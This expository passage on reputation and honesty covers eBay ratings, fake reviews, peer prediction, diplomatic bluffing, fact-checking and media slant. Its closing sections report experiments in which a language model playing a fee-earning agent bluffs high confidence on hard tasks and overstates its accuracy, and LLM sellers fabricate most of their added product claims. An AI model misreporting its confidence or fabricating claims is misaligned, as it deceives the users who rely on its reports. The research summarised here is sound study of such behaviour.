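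Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers take the score at face value. They say this need not be an equilibrium and justify the assumption with evidence that online ratings are inflated. Fully rational buyers who see only limited records can produce cycles of trust and exploitation. Arcaklioglu and Eksin also assume that the seller cares only about its average sales over an infinite future and can't open a new account.

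### Baseball cards on eBay

Buyers on eBay seem to have been too trusting in its early years. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, studied the market for baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Professional graders score the condition from 1 to 10, but many sellers offer ungraded cards and describe the condition themselves. In 2001, an ungraded Ken Griffey Jr. card that its seller called a 10 sold for about $94, while one professionally graded 10 sold for about $1,450. Grading cost at most $20, so a seller who believed the card was a 10 would have had it graded.

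Many buyers still paid extra for ungraded cards that sellers claimed were high grade. Over seven months of auctions, ungraded cards sold for 33% more when the seller claimed a 9, and 51% more when the seller claimed a 10, than when the seller claimed less than 9. Jin and Kato then bought 100 ungraded cards, about half from the sellers making the boldest claims each week and half from sellers in the middle, and sent them to professional graders.

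| | Boldest claims | Middling claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cards bought | 53 | 47 |
| Average grade claimed | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Average true grade of genuine cards | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Counterfeit or never delivered | 9 | 2 |

Buyers could learn nothing about the quality of genuine cards from the bold claims, and the sellers who made those claims were more likely to cheat outright. The sample included only eleven frauds, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

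Sellers with high ratings were less likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all, but among genuine cards, quality was unrelated to the seller's rating. Jin and Kato found that most feedback concerned whether the seller completed the sale on time. A buyer can easily tell that a card hasn't arrived, but may need a magnifying glass to see that a card sold as a 9 is really a 7. In the model's terms, g was fairly high for theft and close to zero for exaggeration. If buyers caught one exaggeration in fifty, a seller who exaggerated nine times in ten would still have a score of 0.85.

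One seller completed seven sales, collected good ratings, and waited until eBay had deleted the details of those sales. The seller then held 27 auctions within a week, defrauded the buyers in 25 of them by sending nothing, and abandoned the account. Arcaklioglu and Eksin's argument against such schemes assumes that the seller has to rebuild the score afterwards, but a seller who can open a new account doesn't have to.

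### What a good record is worth

A seller who can start again with a new account risks only the advantage that an established account has over a new one. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured this advantage in *The value of reputation on eBay*, working with a vintage postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings. The dealer made up 200 matched pairs of lots and randomly assigned one lot of each pair to the established account and the other to one of seven new accounts. The dealer gave the same service under every account.

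In the 198 usable pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Taking prices and unsold lots together, buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and part of the difference may come from repeat customers, who were more common among the established account's bidders.

A price premium of 8.1% for established sellers can deter a single theft by a busy dealer. A dealer who keeps a buyer's money and sends nothing gains the price of one lot, and loses that much in premiums after about 12 sales from a new account. But a seller who cheats 25 buyers at once before leaving would need about 310 sales to lose as much as it stole, ignoring refunds and police action. The premium also has to last for that many sales. New accounts in the experiment collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings without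 measurably closing the price gap.

The premium puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Bad sellers can come back under new names, so buyers have to treat every new seller with some suspicion. If they didn't, no seller would mind losing an old account.

Resnick and colleagues also gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and sold another 35 pairs of lots. The accounts with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers had reason to care about the negative ratings. An earlier analysis of eBay sales found that among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with one earlier bad or neutral rating were about three and a half times as likely to get another. Most likely, few buyers clicked through to the details. At the time, eBay displayed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative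 ones, and Cabral and Hortaçsu found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

Ratings can help buyers choose better sellers even where they do little to change how any one seller behaves. *Reputation and adverse selection* fits a model to data on eBay sellers and estimates that removing the reputation system would cut sellers' profits by 66% and buyers' gains by 35%. In that model, low-quality sellers take a larger share of the market without ratings.

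### Feedback that buyers never leave

Even a buyer who notices a lie may not report it. In eBay's early years, about half of buyers left feedback, and only 1% of the feedback on sellers was negative. If buyers notice 60% of lies and report a third of those, g is 0.2.

Missing ratings do more harm because buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience, a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) cite in *Learning from Online Ratings*. Nosko and Tadelis therefore suggested counting positive ratings as a share of all sales, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales and received one negative rating, but one has 60 positive ratings and the other 30. The usual percentages, which ignore unrated sales, are nearly the same at 98% and 97%, but as shares of all sales they are 60% and 30%. When eBay moved sellers with a high share up the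 search results for a random group of buyers, those buyers were more likely to return. The measure might work less well if eBay published it, because sellers would then pester satisfied customers for ratings.

Some buyers also withheld negative ratings because they feared that sellers would retaliate with one of their own. The quality of the marketplace improved after eBay stopped sellers from doing this.

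A buyer who understands the bias can still learn from ratings. Hui and colleagues fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to tell good sellers from bad ones with more than 95% accuracy. This result applies to buyers who correct for missing ratings, but the evidence from baseball cards suggests that many don't.

### Fake reviews

A seller can also raise its score with fake reviews. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller that lies about every bad phone ends up with a score of zero. If it also buys one fake review for each bad phone, and the platform counts each of these reviews as an honest admission, its score settles at 1/(1 + g), or 0.83 when g is 0.2. Buyers who take that score at face value buy 72 of every 100 phones, compared with 30 from an honest seller.

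*The Market for Fake Reviews* studies sellers on Amazon who recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. The researchers watched the groups, so they knew when each seller started and stopped buying reviews. Buying reviews raised ratings and sales, but the effect faded after about a month. Once sellers stopped buying them, their average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the sellers had poor products, since good products that only needed a few early reviews would have kept their ratings.

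Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but this took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had long since made their extra sales. A penalty that comes so late deters little, as the health agency's case showed. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, which have a reputation to protect outside Amazon. In an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers estimate that as many as 4.5 million sellers used the groups in a year, though this figure must rest on a lot of extrapolation.

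### Who keeps the record honest

Reviewers are sources too, and they may have reasons to misreport. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) discusses a remedy now known as peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. The platform pays reviewers according to how well their reports fit those of other reviewers, so it does not need to know the truth.

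Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and that 80% of buyers like a good product and 20% like a poor one. A buyer who dislikes the product will think it is probably poor, and that another buyer has a 68% chance of disliking it too. If the platform pays a buyer $28 when their review matches another buyer's, chosen at random, an honest bad review earns $19 on average and a false good one $9. A seller would have to offer the buyer about $10 to change the review.

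Paying reviewers simply for agreeing with each other fails when most products are good. If nine in ten are good, a buyer who dislikes one still expects a 62% chance that another buyer will like it, so a false good review earns more on average than an honest bad one. Recession forecasters who repeat the consensus present the same problem, and a proper scoring rule solves it here too. The platform treats a good review as a forecast that the next buyer has a 78% chance of liking the product, and a bad review as a forecast of 62%. It then pays the reviewer according to how well the forecast scores. But the two forecasts are so close that a false review costs the reviewer only about 3% of the top fee on average. To outweigh a $10 bribe, the top fee would have to be about $350.

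Reviewers could also agree to praise everything. Their reviews would then always match and earn them $28 each time, which is more than they would earn by being honest. Fake reviews can also make false praise pay more than honesty, even without an agreement or a bribe. In the even-odds example, this happens once more than about 26% of reviews are fake praise.

Jurca and Faltings also note that peer prediction depends on every customer getting much the same thing, as with a piece of software. A barber can take care over one customer and rush the next, so one customer's experience may be a poor predictor of another's.

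One proposed mechanism lets the provider admit failure and refund the customer before the customer leaves feedback. If the provider insists that the service was good and the customer says it was bad, one of them must be lying, so the provider gets a bad report and the customer pays a small fine. Suppose the refund is $50, the bad report costs the provider $80 in lost business, and the fine is $5. A provider who expects a complaint will refund the $50 to avoid losing $80. But if the provider refuses, complaining costs the customer $5 and doesn't bring the money back, so the provider may refuse in the hope that the customer won't complain.

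Regular customers can answer this by complaining anyway, which builds a reputation for honest reporting and teaches the provider to refund them in future. Jurca and Faltings show that the cost of building this reputation limits how much cheating can go unreported. The quality of the customer's alternatives sets another limit, since a provider who cheats too often loses the customer. This solution is of little use to one-time buyers on a marketplace, who will never benefit from being known to complain.

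The platform could instead buy goods from its own sellers and inspect them, as Jin and Kato did for about $61 a card. Inspections raise g, and the platform can also fine sellers for the lies it catches. In the phone example, if buyers take the score at face value, honesty becomes the seller's best policy when the fine for each caught lie is at least (1 − g)/g times the profit on a sale. That is four times the profit when g is 0.2, and equal to the profit when g is 0.5. Without a score, if buyers believed every listing, the fine would have to be at least 1/g times the profit, or five times at g = 0.2. When buyers catch only one lie in five, the score therefore reduces the required fine by only a fifth.

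## States that bluff and politicians who are fact-checked

Political audiences vary more in how much they want the truth than marketplace buyers, who want to know whether a phone works. A government that hears a threat of war needs to know whether the threat is real, because a wrong guess could lead to a needless war or concession. A voter who believes a false claim about crime may enjoy hearing it and loses very little, since one vote rarely decides an election. A habit of lying can therefore do a foreign minister serious harm while doing a campaigning politician almost none.

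### Why rivals believe threats

Anne Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, uses reputation to explain why diplomacy works even though threats to fight are cheap talk and every state would like to get its way. A state bluffs when it threatens to fight but would back down if its rival pressed on. If rivals catch it bluffing, they don't believe it in the next dispute, and it can no longer win by words alone.

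In a simplified version of Sartori's theory, a state faces a series of disputes. Three in ten are over major issues, worth 12 to it, and the rest are over minor ones, worth 4. Only the state knows which kind each dispute is. War lowers its payoff by 4 and it wins half the time, so fighting is worth 12/2 − 4 = 2 on a major issue and 4/2 − 4 = −2 on a minor one. A rival that believes a threat gives way three times in four. Otherwise, the issue matters so much to the rival that it presses on.

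On a major issue, a trusted state earns 9.5 on average from a threat, while a distrusted one earns 2 because its rival ignores the threat and the state has to fight. Trust is worth 7.5 in each major dispute, or 2.25 per dispute averaged over all disputes. At a discount factor of 0.9, being trusted in all future disputes is worth about 20 today.

Bluffing on a minor issue gives the state a three-in-four chance of winning 4, an expected gain of 3. It also carries a one-in-four chance of exposure, an expected loss of 5.1, so the state concedes. This state tells the truth on small matters to make a true threat believable, whereas the enemy in Sobel's model did so to prepare a large lie. In Sartori's theory, openly conceding a small issue helps a state win the large ones. Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling drew nearly the opposite lesson, that giving way on small matters invites bigger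 challenges.

The state still gains from some bluffs. Suppose an issue unexpectedly turns out to be worth 7. Fighting for it would lose the state 0.5 on average, but bluffing gains it 5.25, slightly more than it expects to lose from reduced trust. The state is thus most tempted to bluff on issues of middling value. Such a bluff usually succeeds because most threats are honest, and a successful bluff goes undetected because the rival gives way without learning that the state would have backed down. An impatient state, with a discount factor below about 0.84, gains by bluffing even on minor issues, so rivals who understand this ignore its threats.

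In 1950, the United States dismissed China's warnings that it would enter the Korean War, although they were true. Sartori attributes this partly to China's earlier, unfulfilled threats to take Taiwan.

### The leader's reputation or the country's

The leader who makes a threat may not be in office for the country's later disputes. If a leader cares only about the disputes they handle, and has a 15% chance of leaving office before the next one, the discount factor in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.77, and the leader bluffs.

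Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, ask whether a reputation for bluffing attaches to the country or to the leader. If it attaches to the country, voters gain nothing by removing a leader who has been caught, because rivals will distrust the successor too. If it attaches to the leader, a successor starts with a clean record, so voters have a reason to replace the leader. The leader then risks losing office as well as trust, so threats should be more credible in countries where voters can easily remove a leader. A leader in a final term does not face this added risk, however.

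It is doubtful that voters behave this way. In a 2007 survey experiment by Michael Tomz, disapproval of an imaginary president was about 16 percentage points higher when the president made an empty threat than when the president stayed out of the crisis. But in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, Nomikos (2019) doubts that concern for the country's reputation explains much of what voters think about foreign policy. Historical case studies found that voters' anger about empty threats played a secondary role, and only where the public already wanted a hard line.

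Answers about imaginary leaders may also overstate the penalty. Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019), in *Norms versus Action*, found that Brazilian voters strongly punished mayors for malfeasance in hypothetical cases but took no action when they received the same information about their own mayor. Voters probably punish lying less in practice than in hypothetical cases too.

### Whether past behaviour changes later disputes

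Statistical evidence on states' reputations is mixed. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett (1984) studied 54 crises in which a state tried to deter an attack on an ally or other partner, and found that the state's past behaviour in crises made little systematic difference to whether it succeeded. Sartori's own tests, in the 2005 book *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, suggest that rivals are more likely to resist a state they have recently caught bluffing. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) studied which states get into disputes in the first place, and found that past behaviour was closely connected with later challenges.

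Part of the disagreement is about which disputes to count. Most rivals never challenge a state with a reputation for standing firm. Those that do are unusually determined, so the state may win no more of its crises than a weaker-looking one would. Comparing crisis outcomes can therefore miss the effect of a reputation that prevented many crises.

The tests also measure different things. A state that backs down without having made a threat has shown little resolve but hasn't lied, so in Sartori's theory its next threat should be as credible as before. Counting every retreat as damage to reputation therefore doesn't test that theory.

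Leaders' statements show that they sometimes consider an opponent's record. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* describes how Saddam Hussein cited the American withdrawal from Lebanon after an attack on US marines as evidence of weakness. Later withdrawals reinforced his belief that the United States would not risk heavy casualties to remove him. Saddam was judging American resolve more than American honesty. Daryl Press, after studying the records of several crises, argued that leaders mostly judge threats by their opponent's current power and interests. A leader who has already decided to resist can also cite whichever past retreats support that decision.

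### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Rival governments find out for themselves whether a threat was a bluff. Most voters lack the time or means to check a politician's claims, so fact-checking organisations do it for them. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether the prospect of being fact-checked makes politicians more careful.

A field experiment covered 1,169 state legislators in nine US states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had local partners. In the months before the November 2012 election, researchers sent a randomly chosen third of them three letters each. The letters described the damage a bad rating could do to a politician's reputation and chances of re-election, and included examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy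 of politicians' statements, and the rest received nothing.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rated a claim "half true" or worse | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| News article or blog questioned a claim | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Either | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The warning reduced the chance of public criticism by 1.6 percentage points, or more than half. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3 points to no effect. The result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. It also rests on few cases, since five warned legislators faced criticism and about eleven would have at the other groups' rate. Taken alone, the drop in PolitiFact ratings could easily be due to chance.

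Warned legislators didn't appear to speak less, but Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that they may have made fewer specific claims. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, measured this directly by collecting everything 55 Italian members of parliament said publicly over 16 weeks in 2021. Each week for ten weeks, they randomly picked one member who made a false claim the week before. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checker, then published a check of one of that member's false claims and tagged the politician on Twitter.

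The ten politicians then made fewer false statements, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Those who were eligible but not picked also improved, probably because a bad week tends to precede a better one, but by less than half as much. The response was larger among politicians whom the fact-checker had corrected in the previous year, so it is unlikely that they had been unaware of their mistakes. Mattozzi and colleagues think each exposure may hurt more than the last.

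But the politicians didn't make more true statements. They spoke less, and a larger share of what they said was impossible to verify. A penalty for false statements gives a politician as much reason to be vague as to be truthful. Across the main study and two supporting samples, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements (3.6%) were checkable, and 448 of those were false.

Reposting on social media is another way to avoid blame. Marsili (2025) points out in *How online misinformation works* that it spreads somebody else's claim while letting the reposter disown it. Donald Trump replied "All it was is a retweet" when an interviewer asked him about reposting false crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account.

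Legal penalties can also make politicians say less. Since 2024, a Brazilian government body has monitored candidates' online behaviour and prosecuted those who spread falsehoods. *Supply-Side Approaches to Misinformation* (Mello) reports a field experiment with almost 3,000 mayors seeking re-election. Telling them about the penalties made them share less false content but also post less overall. Gentler reminders may have reduced falsehoods as much without this side effect.

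### Voters who accept a correction and keep their candidate

Fact-checks can correct voters' beliefs without reducing their support for the politician. During the 2016 US campaign, Brendan Nyhan and three co-authors showed people fact-checks of claims Trump made in a speech and a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on attitudes towards him. An experiment with 2,480 French voters in 2017 gave similar results. Misleading claims about refugees by the presidential candidate Marine Le Pen persuaded voters, and official figures corrected their beliefs without reducing support for her. The researchers suggest that the corrections kept voters' attention on immigration, her strongest subject.

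Late in the 2020 US campaign, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments in which they questioned the same people more than once, reported in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*. Factual corrections still affected beliefs a week later. The article also reported effects after more than two weeks, but *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws that claim.

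Corrections can also change what people share. Beeder and Sørensen, in *Replication Report*, reproduced a French study in which fact-checks made people about 45% less likely to share false statements by right-wing populist parties. The effect was similar whether people had to see the fact-check or chose to. People who share a claim risk their own reputation. In surveys with about 3,000 participants, people expected to gain more standing from sharing true news than false news, even when the news favoured their own party.

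Ausubel, Davies and Porter (2025), in *The Reputational Penalty*, report three studies of false claims about abortion. Fact-checks lowered people's opinion of the politicians who had made the claims, but only when those politicians were not well known.

Bayes' rule gives one possible reason. Suppose a careless politician makes three times as many false claims as a careful one. Each correction then divides the odds that the politician is careful by three. A voter who knows nothing about the politician and starts at 50% drops to 25%. One who starts at 95% drops only to 86%, and one who starts at 5% drops to 2%. By the time a politician is famous, few voters are still undecided about them.

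Even a voter who concludes that a politician is careless may not switch, because the alternative is usually an opponent whose policies the voter dislikes, whereas a phone buyer can get much the same phone from another seller. Supporters sometimes applaud a falsehood. Barrett (2025), in *Some Facts About Fact-Checking*, gives the example of Trump's pardons for people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Many supporters cheered the pardons on the basis of the false claim that police had "waved in" the attackers. Repeating a claim that opponents ridicule can show loyalty, in which case the speaker gains standing with the group because the claim is false.

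Many voters never see the correction. During the 2016 US campaign, fewer than 3% of people who saw an article that fact-checkers later found to contain misinformation also read the fact-check.

### Why agreement looks like accuracy

Voters who want the truth can still reward slanted reporting. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation*, readers don't know how good a newspaper is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already think. This is reasonable, since a good newspaper is more often right and readers think their own view is probably right. Newspapers therefore slant their reports towards readers' beliefs to look accurate.

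Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a new law has reduced crime. The reader thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 80% of the time), and assumes that it reports honestly. An excellent newspaper would report a fall in crime with a probability of 0.9, and an ordinary one with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. After reading that crime fell, the reader puts the chance that the newspaper is excellent at

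0.9 / (0.9 + 0.74) = 0.55.

After reading that it didn't fall, the chance is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.26) = 0.28.

Now suppose an ordinary newspaper's reporters have found that crime didn't fall. Before they started, the editor thought both answers equally likely, so the finding has an 80% chance of being right. Reporting what the reader expects is still better for the newspaper's reputation, unless the truth is likely to come out. If it does, a correct report raises the newspaper's reputation to 1/1.8 = 0.56 and a wrong one reduces it to zero. The last column shows how likely the truth must be to come out for honest reporting to be better for the newspaper's reputation.

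| How sure the reader is that crime fell | Reputation after agreeing | Reputation after contradicting | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.44 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.28 | 45% |
| 99% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 60% |

Unlike the recession forecaster, who repeated the consensus to look skilled because it was probably right, this editor slants the report toward the reader's view despite thinking that view is probably wrong. Readers who expect slant discount it, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that everyone, including the newspapers, can end up worse off than with honest reporting.

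Slant should therefore be rare where readers soon learn the truth, as with sports results, and common where the evidence stays disputed, as it often does with the effects of a law. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* links newspapers' positions to their readers' beliefs, noting that the vast majority of newspapers in traditionally Republican states endorsed George W. Bush in the 2000 US election. Endorsements are opinions, so this shows only that newspapers lean the same way as their readers, and some may do so because they share their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also implies that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, presumably because a rival's report may expose a slanted one.

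The same reasoning applies to a fact-checker. If the reader in the example believes a politician's claim with 90% confidence and a fact-checker of unknown quality rejects it, the reader's confidence in the claim falls to 50%, and their confidence that the fact-checker is excellent falls from 50% to 28%. In an experiment in Argentina, people thought less of the fact-checking organisation Chequeado when its verdict went against their side than when it went in their favour. A fact-checker that keeps correcting the same audience can lose its ability to impose a reputational penalty on politicians, even if every verdict is right.

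One answer is for people to hear corrections from their own side. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports experimental evidence that this can work. But partisan fact-checkers have the same reason as newspapers to please their audience, so they may seldom correct their own side's politicians.

### After Meta dropped its fact-checkers

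Meta, which owns Facebook, used to pay independent fact-checkers to review posts, and it attached warnings to those they rated false. These posts attracted less engagement, and the users who had posted them became less active. Most of the effect seems to have come from users' reactions to the rating rather than from Facebook making the posts harder to find, which suggests the rating itself carried a reputational cost.

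In April 2025, Meta replaced the programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and other users rate them. Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. This protects the notes from the suspicion of bias that Chequeado faced, since people on the reader's own side have approved them. But on a question that divides the parties, the two sides may never agree on a note, which leaves the false claim uncorrected. In September 2025, Meta said that users had written about 15,000 notes since the change and that it had published 6% of them.

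## AI agents that report on their own work

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out work by itself. A person who wants to give an agent a task can find out whether it is able to do it only by letting it try, whereas anyone can in principle check a politician's claim about crime. Before the agent tries, she may have little to go on except its own statement of how confident it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models what happens to such statements when the agent earns a fee for every task it gets.

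The numbers here come from their experiment. In each of two rounds, the user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but costs her 0.50 in effort, or pay the agent 0.10 to try, whether or not it succeeds. The agent succeeds at 85% of the tasks it finds easy and 15% of those it finds hard. It knows which kind it has, and reports either "high" or "low" confidence. Doing the task herself leaves the user with 0.50, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is at least 60%.

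The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user updates her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability over time, but she sees a task's outcome only if she delegated it.

### Why honest reporting unravels

A user who expects every agent to be honest blames any failure on bad luck, as the market commentator's trusting followers would. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report "high", take the fee and fail without looking dishonest. The bluff also makes the agent look more able. If the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is able, a "high" report raises that probability to 80% and a "low" report lowers it to 20%. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

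In the second and last round, if the user is still listening, a strategic agent reports "high" whatever the task. The user is better off listening if at least 64% of "high" reports come from easy tasks, because the agent's average chance of success is then at least 60%.

### How much one failure matters

In the first round, a strategic agent with a hard task must weigh the fee it can earn now against the user's trust in the second round. The table shows three starting points. Each percentage is the chance that a "high" report is genuine if strategic agents always say "high", so the user delegates when it is above 64%.

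| Range of reputation | Initial belief that the agent is honest / able | First round | Second round, after a success | Second round, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 90% / 90% | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| Fragile | 50% / 50% | 67% | 76% | 43% |
| Exposed | 85% / 2.5% | 65% | 59% | 26% |

The user still trusts an agent with a robust reputation after it fails, because she thinks bad luck is the more likely explanation. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, no matter how much it cares about the future.

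When reputation is fragile, a single failure loses the user. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, so it earns the agent one fee now and costs it, on average, 0.85 of a fee later. The agent has a reason to hold back only if the second round, which represents its whole future with this user, is worth at least 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as much as the first. This is the basic condition for truthful reporting with a detection probability of 0.85. Arghal and colleagues call this cutoff the myopia threshold, and an agent that values the future less than this always bluffs.

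A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, because complete honesty would break down again. With the even odds in the table, it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. The user takes a "low" report as a sign of both honesty and low ability, and at this bluffing rate the two effects exactly balance. Making the agent more patient does not change this rate, only how often the user trusts the agent in the second round when she is undecided.

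In the exposed range, which is tiny at these numbers, even a success cannot save the agent's reputation, because the user thinks so few tasks are easy for the agent that they take a "high" report mostly as a sign of a strategic agent. A strategic agent bluffs on every hard task if the first round is worth more to it than the second.

### Why an agent might hide its confidence

An agent that turns away an easy task by reporting "low" leaves no evidence of failure, but it gives up a likely fee and a likely success. Under-reporting therefore benefits the agent only if the user regards a "low" report at least as favorably as a "high" one.

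Under-reporting can happen when most agents are strategic. Suppose 70% are strategic and say "low" about every easy task and "high" about more than three in seven hard tasks. A "low" report is then better evidence of an easy task than a "high" one, so the user does best to interpret the reports in reverse. Honest agents work against this because they always say "high" about easy tasks. Under-reporting equilibria therefore exist only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority, as Arghal and colleagues show, and an agent that under-reports must also bluff on some hard tasks.

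### A language model in the agent's place

In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, played the agent. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so any false report was a choice and not a mistake about its ability. The prompt also described the model as strategic and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. A formula that applied Bayes' rule played the user. Arghal and colleagues combined 25 sets of beliefs that the user might hold about the agent with four weights on the first round, which made 100 situations. In each situation, they asked the model for a report on each kind of task 20 times.

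The model reported "high" on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. It almost never under-reported, so the experiment could not test the part of the theory about under-reporting. The next table compares its bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium. The myopia threshold corresponds to a weight of 46%.

| Weight on the first round | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
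| Robust reputation: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile reputation: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile reputation: equilibrium (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model bluffed more once the present mattered enough, whether its reputation was fragile or robust. This roughly matches the theory for a fragile reputation, but with a robust one, a failure could not have hurt the model.

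The prompt also asked the model what it expected to earn in each round from each report, and these answers explain much of the gap. When its own figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. Where she was certain to delegate after a "high" report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. In the robust range, where the second fee was certain, it expected to earn only 44% of that fee. When Arghal and colleagues applied the theory's decision rule to the model's expectations about the second round, they predicted a 17-point jump in bluffing in the robust range, close to the actual jump of 16 points. If this account is right, a model that predicted its users' behaviour more accurately would bluff more.

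However, the model gave its expectations in the same answer as its report, so they may partly be justifications for it. The share of hard tasks on which it bluffed also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. When the prompt asked only for a report, the user's level of trust barely affected the model's behavior.

A second test used 478 real multiple-choice mathematics questions, without telling the model its chances. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 0.096 outside the game and 0.192 inside it. Only part of this increase is exaggeration, because stated confidence rose from 82% to 86% while accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse. The reports did become less useful, since answers the model claimed to be at least 90% sure of were right 87% of the time outside the game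 and 74% inside it.

### What bluffing costs the user

A user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task, since she averages 0.75 instead of 0.50, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If half of all tasks are hard and every agent is strategic, a user who trusts the agents loses about 0.126 per task when they bluff on 56% of the hard ones, which cancels the 0.125 she gains from the easy ones.

In a fuller calculation that mixes honest and strategic agents and covers both rounds, Arghal and colleagues found that the model's reporting eliminated 68% of the gains a trusting user could have made from delegation. A user who knows exactly how often agents bluff recovers less than a third of the loss, because she can no longer tell from a "high" report which tasks are easy. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, but the experiment did not measure this.

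Training agents to judge their own abilities better would not solve this problem, since the model bluffed even when it knew its chances exactly. Proper scoring rules would reward accurate reports, but the user in the game pays the same fee whether the agent succeeds or fails. If the user paid only for successes, an agent that bluffed on a hard task would still earn 15% of the fee on average. If the agent also had to pay the user at least 18% of the fee after each failure, bluffing on such a task would lose it money on average, even if it had no reputation to protect.

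### A penalty based on complaints

An online marketplace cannot easily impose such a charge, because it often doesn't know whether a seller's claim was false. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based on buyers' complaints instead. Peer prediction also works without knowing the truth, but it needs reviewers who answer honestly when paid to. In the paper's simulated markets, 30 language-model sellers competed with listings for real products. Each seller saw some of its product's true features and the rival listings, and could add claims of its own. Under competition, between 63% and 80% of the added claims were fabricated, even though the prompt told the sellers to be honest.

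In the simulation, some misled buyers complain, and so do about one in twenty satisfied buyers. The penalty therefore ignores complaint rates of up to 7.5%. Above that level, it lowers the seller's rating in proportion to the excess, which reduces their sales. The penalty is harsher on sellers with high ratings because buyers check them less, so each lie is less likely to produce a complaint. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint.

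Yang and colleagues tested whether sellers would change what they wrote over six rounds, using Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The penalty by itself made almost no difference to fabrication. Fabrication fell when a short note was added to the prompt after any round in which the seller's rating dropped. The note reminded the seller to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, without mentioning honesty. With the note kept in memory for later rounds, fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than without a penalty in the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower in the other two. A neutral note sent at the same moments had no effect. If the note was dropped from memory once the seller's rating recovered, the seller started fabricating again.

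Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty, because sellers fabricated freely when there was no penalty for lying. But the researchers did not test the reflective note without a penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lost sales from the effect of a hint to behave differently. Explaining the link between fabrication, ratings and sales in every prompt was much less effective, leaving fabrication near 50%. Reputation theory assumes that a source connects a lost sale with the lie that caused it, and these models apparently needed help to do so. Even when sellers keep lying, the penalty partly protects buyers because low-rated sellers sell less.

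A seller that understood the rule perfectly could limit its fabrication to keep complaints at the level the platform ignores. In the model, this does little harm as long as complaints are a reasonably good sign of lying. When Yang and colleagues told the language models to try this, the models fabricated too much, 47% to 77% of their added claims, and lost their ratings.

### Lying in repeated games

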